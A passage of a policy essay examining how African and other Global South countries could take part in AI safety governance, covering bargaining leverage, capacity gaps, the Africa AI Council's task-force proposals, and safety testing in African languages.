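The analogy can be partly defended. Rules on frontier AI would apply to a handful of companies, so exempting Malawi would make almost no difference to safety. Exempting India might reduce safety considerably once its gigawatt sites are running. The authors also overlook a better climate precedent. Small island states campaigned for years to limit global warming to 1.5°C, and the Paris Agreement adopted that limit as an aim alongside the weaker one of well below 2°C. Those states had almost no emissions to bargain with and wanted a stricter goal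 for everyone because they would suffer most. Their campaign is much closer to Abungu's case, although the world has not kept its emissions in line with the goal.

The UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD) is another example of how countries can have a say without having much power. In the 1960s the Group of 77 won decision-making by consensus there, which, the authors write, gave every country an equal stake. But governments negotiated the binding trade rules elsewhere, in what became the WTO. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI looks a lot like UNCTAD, because every state may speak there but none can make rules.

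### The case for inviting them early

Abungu, Malonza and Adan want Global South countries included in international AI safety efforts from the start. They argue that countries that have to fight for a voice will distrust these efforts and may not support the results. They reject the objection that this support is unnecessary if the countries can't build highly capable AI, because India, at least, may be able to, and because excluding so many affected people would anger influential communities in rich countries, some of which have large immigrant populations from the Global South.

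The point about rich countries' voters is the weakest. The authors offer no polling or past case to support it, and it's hard to think of an election decided by who attended a technology summit. The point about trust is better. Digital Watch noted frustration at the February 2026 roundtable on safe AI in New Delhi about the gap between AI development and African participation, but also many practical suggestions.

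However, inviting countries to take part may not be enough to produce agreement. When the UN Secretary-General opened the Geneva dialogue in July, he argued that if countries align on how they test systems and assign responsibility, safety will spread along with the technology. Orembo objects that this assumes countries already agree on what safety is. A Kenyan regulator has little reason to spend money enforcing a testing standard that ignores the harms Kenyans complain about. On this view, early inclusion matters because the definition of safety is open only at the start.

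Much of the distrust is also aimed at companies. Ebner, Jamal and colleagues surveyed and interviewed experts for *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, an applied research project for the Graduate Institute in Geneva that used Latin America as its main case. The experts trusted companies least of all the actors in AI governance, mainly because of their profit motives and lack of transparency. They also said the main barriers to acting ahead of time were a lack of political priority, legal authority, technical knowledge and shared interests. More seats for governments would help with some of these problems, but wouldn't make companies such as OpenAI or Google more transparent.

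### If governments decide they need advanced AI

Abungu, Malonza and Adan worry that inclusion could backfire if Global South governments come to see highly capable AI as essential to development. They cite a 2018 report from the consultancy Access Partnership and the University of Pretoria, which relayed a projection that AI could double growth rates in countries like the United States and China by 2035. The report urged African countries to adopt AI, since even a fraction of that growth would greatly reduce poverty. Governments that believe this might back weak international rules, relax data protection to attract developers, and keep labour laws lax so that data labelling stays cheap. Abungu, Malonza and Adan suggest training conferences to teach officials about the risks.

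Ruto was enthusiastic about the promise of a billion dollars, recalling that "We clapped", and told officials to hurry the paperwork. But a government can want a data centre without wanting weak rules, and some African organizations ask for both investment and strict limits. In its submission to the UN, the Global Center on AI Governance called for red lines based on human rights, ideally in a global convention, and for a fund to build computing capacity in the Global South. The Center is a think tank, though, and doesn't speak for governments. A finance minister might accept the fund without supporting the red lines.

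The two demands could still be combined in a bargain in which poorer countries support tight controls on frontier developers and receive computing power and access to safe models in return. This would apply the principle of differentiated responsibility to AI. It would also do more than a training conference, because officials wouldn't have to give up their belief, which may well be true, that AI will help their countries.

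### What they could bargain with

Any such bargain requires the other side to need something, and in each of the successful cases it did. The nuclear powers needed votes to extend their treaty. A climate agreement without India would have left out a huge and growing source of emissions. At Doha, the rich countries wanted to launch a new round of trade talks, which required consensus among WTO members.

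The AI processes offer much less influence. Summit declarations are voluntary, so a country can't block anything by refusing to sign. At the UN, developing countries have enough votes to create bodies over American objections, as they did with the scientific panel, but their votes can't bind an American company. Ebner and colleagues add that governments and AI companies make many of the crucial decisions in bilateral agreements, outside multilateral forums. Kenya's failed data centre came out of such an agreement, and Kenya could not supply what the project needed.

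India can influence AI development and its rules. It has sites for data centers and a vast market, and it will soon have some of the largest computing facilities outside the United States and China. The weak-link argument applies to India because rules on training that leave it out will have a serious gap. This gives India leverage, as its emissions did in the Paris climate talks. Malaysia and Indonesia have similar but less leverage. For most of Africa, the argument has weakened since 2023 because nobody could move a frontier training run to a country without enough electricity to host it.

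Global South countries could bargain as a group. An opinion article in Peoples Dispatch calls for a "Digital Bandung", named after the 1955 conference of African and Asian leaders, at which these countries would set shared standards and negotiate together. It cites the Democratic Republic of Congo, which produces much of the world's cobalt, a mineral used in data centres. But withholding cobalt would hurt electric car makers more than AI companies, and would deprive Congo of badly needed income. Global South countries would probably have more leverage if they bargained over access to their combined market, as Brazil's dispute with Meta suggests.

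Countries without such leverage may get further with smaller requests. Ebner and colleagues found that near-term cooperation was most feasible on capacity-building, incident reporting and a shared vocabulary of risks, since none of these requires anyone to reveal sensitive details or share computing power. African countries can also report incidents that developers elsewhere would miss, such as a model giving dangerous medical advice to Hausa speakers in Nigeria.

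## Barriers to participation and proposals for building capacity

To show that a model gives Hausa speakers dangerous medical advice, someone has to ask it medical questions in Hausa and have a doctor check the answers. The results then have to reach a body that will act on them. The texts Abungu co-wrote in 2024 and 2025 offer explanations for why this seldom happens and propose several ways to organize it.

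### What keeps countries out

The United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%, leaving about 5% for everyone else, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). Segun and colleagues put Africa's share of the world's supercomputers below 1%, and point out that this limits safety work too, because complex automated tests of frontier models need a lot of computing. Simpler tests need less, and a researcher in Kano can run one on a modest budget by sending a few thousand questions to a commercial chatbot, since the company's data centres do the computing.

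Experts may be harder to find than computers. *The Africa AI Language Model Project*, from the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, reports that Africa has relatively many specialists in language AI but too few in evaluation and governance, and that senior people are leaving for Europe and the Gulf. As a result, governments have little research on what AI might do in their own countries. In their Brookings brief, Wiaterek and colleagues call this a key bottleneck, since a regulator can't easily write rules for a risk nobody has studied locally.

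Many African governments also put AI safety far behind using AI for economic growth, understandably, given the expected gains. The Brookings brief cites an estimate that AI will contribute $2.9 trillion to the African economy by 2030, roughly the continent's current annual output. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) reply in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* that spending on safety helps innovation. Their argument is convincing for a bank whose chatbot drives customers away by misquoting loan terms in Swahili, but less so for biological weapons, because a finance minister who funds research on that risk will see no extra growth from it.

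*Voice and Access in AI* (Adan, Trager et al., 2024), the Oxford white paper that Abungu co-wrote, adds English-centred data to the list of barriers. Models trained mostly on English work less well for speakers of other languages, and researchers have less text in those languages for building tests to measure the problem. Technology companies are now adding African languages, but Segun and colleagues worry that the companies will favour the most profitable ones and create a new hierarchy among languages.

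The white paper also describes how the states that lead in AI restrict what they share because the technology has military as well as civilian uses, which more money wouldn't change. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* lists this barrier alongside the lack of common rules and companies' doubts about profits in poorer markets.

The security concern has substance. At a 2025 webinar that Research ICT Africa summarized, Darlington Akogo of the health company minoHealth AI described testing whether an AI agent without guardrails could design toxic substances. Akogo's paper concluded that such models had significant potential for misuse. This is frontier safety research by an African researcher, but a security agency wouldn't want results of this kind to circulate widely. A government that has no trusted institute will struggle to obtain such information, and the lack of it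 will make a good institute hard to build.

### A working group, then a task force

Wiaterek and colleagues addressed their proposals to the Africa AI Council in May 2025, a month after its endorsement in Kigali. Smart Africa, the alliance of some 40 countries that initiated the Council, had published little about its plans, so the proposals could still influence the Council's agenda.

They wanted the Council to start with a temporary working group of African experts, which it could convene immediately. The group would agree on a common African position on AI risks, advise the Council on strategy and represent it in international forums. The Council would host the group but leave it free to work with others across the continent.

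The Council would then create a permanent task force to check whether models in use in Africa meet safety standards and to do the missing research on local risks. The task force would also help countries set up national safety units with their own tests and risk frameworks. As those units matured, the task force would become a forum for them to compare methods and results.

Wiaterek and colleagues give two main reasons for a regional body. The first is that most countries can't respond alone, so they should pool their experts and money. The second is that they can't respond quickly. Recent plans for national AI governance run for 12 months or more, some beyond 24, and a regional task force could protect countries while they write their own strategies. The pooling argument is stronger. If ten governments each hired two of the continent's few evaluation specialists, none would have a working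 team. But a regional body probably wouldn't be faster, since 40 governments usually take longer to agree than one.

In their brief, Wiaterek and colleagues call for "sovereign" capacity, by which they mean that Africans should be able to assess AI risks themselves and protect their societies, including through binding rules, without relying too much on foreign experts. They still want international cooperation, and they explicitly reject sovereignty as a cover for authoritarian rule. This goal is fairly modest, because a country can test foreign models without building its own. Segun and colleagues use the word more ambitiously when they complain that a shortage of computing power keeps Africa out of "sovereign AI development".

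One of the brief's arguments for the working group was wrong as stated. Wiaterek and colleagues called Africa's exclusion from discussions at the international network of safety institutes a critical gap, but Kenya had belonged to the network since its launch six months earlier. Three months later, a paper by Segun and colleagues, including Wiaterek and Abungu, was accurate on this point.

Only one of Africa's 54 countries, Kenya, belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, and it joined without a dedicated institute of its own. Wiaterek and colleagues argue that countries need to take part to get risk information that others wouldn't volunteer, but Kenya has no duty to pass on what it learns to other countries, such as Malawi. A regional member, such as the Africa AI Council, could be given that duty. The EU's membership as a bloc is a precedent, although the EU can make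 laws and the Africa AI Council can't.

### What the Council has done since

Smart Africa formally established the Council in November 2025 after receiving more than 400 applications, according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025). The Council's job is to make recommendations. Seven of its 15 members are government ministers, from Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe. The other eight include executives from Google, Microsoft and the telecoms company Orange, and the Gates Foundation's director for Africa. They also include Chenai Chair, who spoke at the New Delhi launch of the Global South safety research network, and Vukosi Marivate, a data scientist at the University of Pretoria.

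The Africa AI Council first met in person around the start of March 2026, at a mobile industry fair in Barcelona. Wolfenden (2026), in *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting*, reports progress on coordinating policy, building skills and forming partnerships to speed up AI adoption. These outcomes are too general to show whether anyone discussed testing models.

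By December 2026 the Council had six working groups, on infrastructure, data, talent, markets, investment and governance, according to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026). None focuses on safety, although Wiaterek and colleagues had asked nearly 19 months earlier for a safety group to start at once. The governance group could take on safety, since the 2025 call for nominations assigned it regulation, standards, policy frameworks and ethics, according to iAfrica. But the brief predicted that the Council would emphasize innovation and probably avoid heavy regulation, and so far that looks right.

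The newly launched AI Leaders Collective may offer an inexpensive way to participate. It will bring in outside experts for short projects, each on a single question from one of the working groups. A question such as "How should a health ministry test a chatbot before buying it?" would suit this format, and would probably interest ministers more than a general discussion of catastrophic risk. Smart Africa and its partner, the Digital Impact Alliance, have given no dates for the first projects.

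### Study groups and coalitions

The 2024 CIGI paper had proposed lighter arrangements. Abungu and colleagues suggested that governments appoint expert study groups to advise them specifically on highly capable AI, and that national and regional policies give its risks special attention. They also wanted like-minded countries to form coalitions to press leading AI companies and Western governments to consider the effects on the Global South. Researchers and civil society groups could add pressure at home, or persuade their Western counterparts to ask the companies harder questions.

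A study group is the cheapest proposal, and Lesotho could afford one. But it could be useless without local evidence to study, so the Brookings brief's emphasis on testing is an improvement. The coalition proposal names Western governments as the target, but a coalition would also have to lobby the Chinese government, because an African start-up with little money is quite likely to use a Chinese open-weight model.

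### The African Agenda's five points

Segun and colleagues proposed a larger programme in 2025:

- a policy approach based on human rights, giving priority to the people most vulnerable to AI's social and economic harms
- an African AI safety institute, to test locally developed models, study regional risks and seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models
- public education about AI, from school lessons to online courses and media campaigns
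- an early-warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with tests in at least 25 African languages
- an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security, with a mandate of at least ten years

The institute would do much of what the Brookings task force would do, but the two papers assign the political work to different bodies. The Council belongs to Smart Africa, whereas the forum would belong to the African Union. The African Union has 55 member states, and its AI strategy already calls for an annual safety conference, so it has the better claim to represent the continent. Smart Africa's advantage is that its Council and working groups already exist.

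To show the need for their plan, Segun and colleagues cite the Global Index on Responsible AI, which found safety activity in 11 of 41 African countries (26.8%). It found none in the other 30, even though the test was easy to pass. A country needed only one kind of evidence, from government policy, government action or outside organizations. Only Kenya had all three, and its policy evidence was a digital masterplan that called for a future AI strategy and more research.

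However, the researchers collected the data between November 2021 and November 2023, before the African Union adopted its AI strategy and before South Africa published a draft framework with a section on safety. The Global Center on AI Governance planned to launch a second edition of the index in July 2026, so the 26.8% figure is best read as a baseline.

The riskiest of the five points is the early-warning system. It would look for malicious content in real time on social media, messaging services and radio, and help journalists, communities and the authorities respond. A government could use the same system to find its critics. Segun and colleagues themselves describe Nigeria asking Twitter for access that would let it delete posts it considered anti-government. Their human-rights approach is meant to prevent such abuse, but a principle won't stop a security service that already has the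 software. It would be safer to let universities or press organizations run the system and publish its warnings.

### Trading safety for access

*Voice and Access in AI* is the only one of these texts that gives equal weight to what the leading AI states want. Adan and colleagues consider options ranging from building models domestically to "structured access", in which a developer keeps control of a model and lets others use it under conditions. They propose three approaches to reconciling participation with security. As the names suggest, "interest alignment" means finding arrangements that also benefit the leading states, "participatory architecture" means giving other countries a real part in institutions, and "safety assurance" means showing that wider access won't create unacceptable dangers.

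The last of these gives the leading states a practical reason to support African testing capacity. Suppose Ghana wants a powerful biology model for its hospitals. An American developer might agree if a competent local institute could monitor the model's use and report problems. Without such an institute, the developer has to trust an untested system or refuse. Local monitoring would also make it more practical to offer countries access to AI in return for their support for strict rules.

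The danger is that the leading states would decide how much assurance is enough and could keep raising the requirement, so poorer countries would need the conditions in writing before they spent money on meeting them. Some of the same researchers, without Abungu, have continued this work in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), which argues that the current path of AI development could exclude billions of people from its benefits and that AI governance lacks systematic mechanisms to prevent this.

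The white paper's near-term recommendations are more ordinary and include better internet connections, national data infrastructure, AI education and stronger regional bodies. These would be worth having even if no frontier developer offered a deal.

### What tests in African languages would show

According to Wiaterek and colleagues, large language models perform systematically worse and make more false claims in African languages than in English. Safeguards against harmful requests can also be weaker in African languages.

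That was the position in May 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, but probably unevenly. Swahili has far more written material online than most African languages, so a model might now be good enough for a clinic in Dar es Salaam and still be dangerous in a village where people speak only Hadza. An average score for "African languages" would not show this difference, and developers have little commercial reason to test the smaller languages. Segun and colleagues want to start with 25 of the continent's 2,000 or so languages, but those 25 could cover a large share of its people.

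An American safety test translated into Hausa would catch only some of the problems. Segun and colleagues cite a warning from research on maternal health in southern Africa that AI tools could repeat biases because their data leave out culturally relevant practices and knowledge. A model could make this mistake even in perfect Zulu, so testing teams need midwives as well as linguists.

Content moderation shows why local knowledge matters for safety. In 2020, Meta's algorithm wrongly flagged posts in the Middle East and North Africa 77% of the time, according to Segun and colleagues. During Ethiopia's Tigray war, Meta's moderation missed hate speech and violent content. Adjusting the software's strictness in either direction would have worsened one of these problems, so Meta needed people who could tell an insult from a threat in the relevant languages.

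### ILINA as a working example

Wiaterek and colleagues suggest that the task force build on existing centres, including ILINA and the MIND Institute at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. ILINA works on a much smaller scale than the bodies they propose and mainly helps individual researchers get started.

For the 2025 Junior Research Fellowship, ILINA published a list of open questions that applicants could develop into projects. They included how existing law could help prevent an AI catastrophe, how to stop advanced AI from leading to large biological attacks, and what Global South governments can do to steer AI development towards safety. Abungu, Malonza and Adan had tackled this last question in 2023.

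Some people who went through the programme have since published or studied in the field. Iradukunda, the CIGI paper's other lead author, went from ILINA to a master's in law at Harvard. Raqda Sayidali co-wrote the same paper as an ILINA researcher while an undergraduate at Strathmore. ILINA also published an article by Grace Chege on whether the African Union's AI strategy contained concrete safety proposals. Segun and colleagues later cited the article when they criticized the strategy for its limited technical measures.

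People who publish with the programme's coordinator are likely to be among its most successful, so these cases are weak evidence about the typical fellow. Iradukunda's move to Harvard could also be an example of the brain drain. But Abungu has run ILINA while studying at Cambridge, so researchers can leave Africa and still contribute to African work.

Who chooses the research topics is a harder question. The first item on ILINA's list refers applicants to a collection of ideas by Markus Anderljung, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain. Another item is about how to make Global South governments "more concerned about the existential risks", which assumes that they should be. According to Digital Watch, Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, set aside speculative future risks at the February roundtable in New Delhi and named dependence on foreign AI and the extraction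 of African data as immediate concerns. An African safety programme that studied only speculative future risks would have trouble gaining his support.

### Foreign money and missing powers

Dependence on foreign funders could pull a regional task force away from local priorities in the same way. A donor can do this without interfering with any findings, by paying for work on biological weapons but not on loan software. The Council already relies on outsiders to some extent. When the Brookings brief came out, the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, was among the partners helping to develop the Council's strategy and run its secretariat.

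Wiaterek and colleagues reply in part that sovereign capacity and international partnership go together, and they list the task force's autonomy among the matters the Council must settle. But formal autonomy won't help much if one donor can close the office by withdrawing its funding. African governments could prevent that fairly cheaply by paying the staff themselves. Twenty specialists at $50,000 a year would cost $1 million annually, or $25,000 for each of 40 countries. Computing and travel would cost extra, but foreign donors could pay for those without controlling the staff.

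Google and Microsoft each have an executive on the Council, and the task force would be testing their products. The executives' presence could help testers get answers quickly, but it could also discourage the Council from publishing an embarrassing result. A university would therefore probably be a better host for the task force than the Council's secretariat.

Neither a university nor the Council could force a developer to hand over a model or fix it. As a partial answer, Segun and colleagues propose that the African Union forum negotiate collectively with technology companies for fairer terms and better safeguards. National regulators could provide some of the missing enforcement power. Segun and colleagues cite counts of 36 African countries with data protection laws and 39 with laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime. Nigeria's competition regulator fined Meta $220 million in 2024 over its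 treatment of WhatsApp users' data, and a tribunal upheld the fine the following year. Such a regulator could make good use of a task force's evidence, though a smaller country would have more trouble collecting a fine.

This would work best for products that companies sell in Africa. On misaligned AI, the task force would have to use its findings to persuade the governments that can regulate frontier developers, so it would need regular contact with those governments' safety institutes. Kenya could help arrange that contact.
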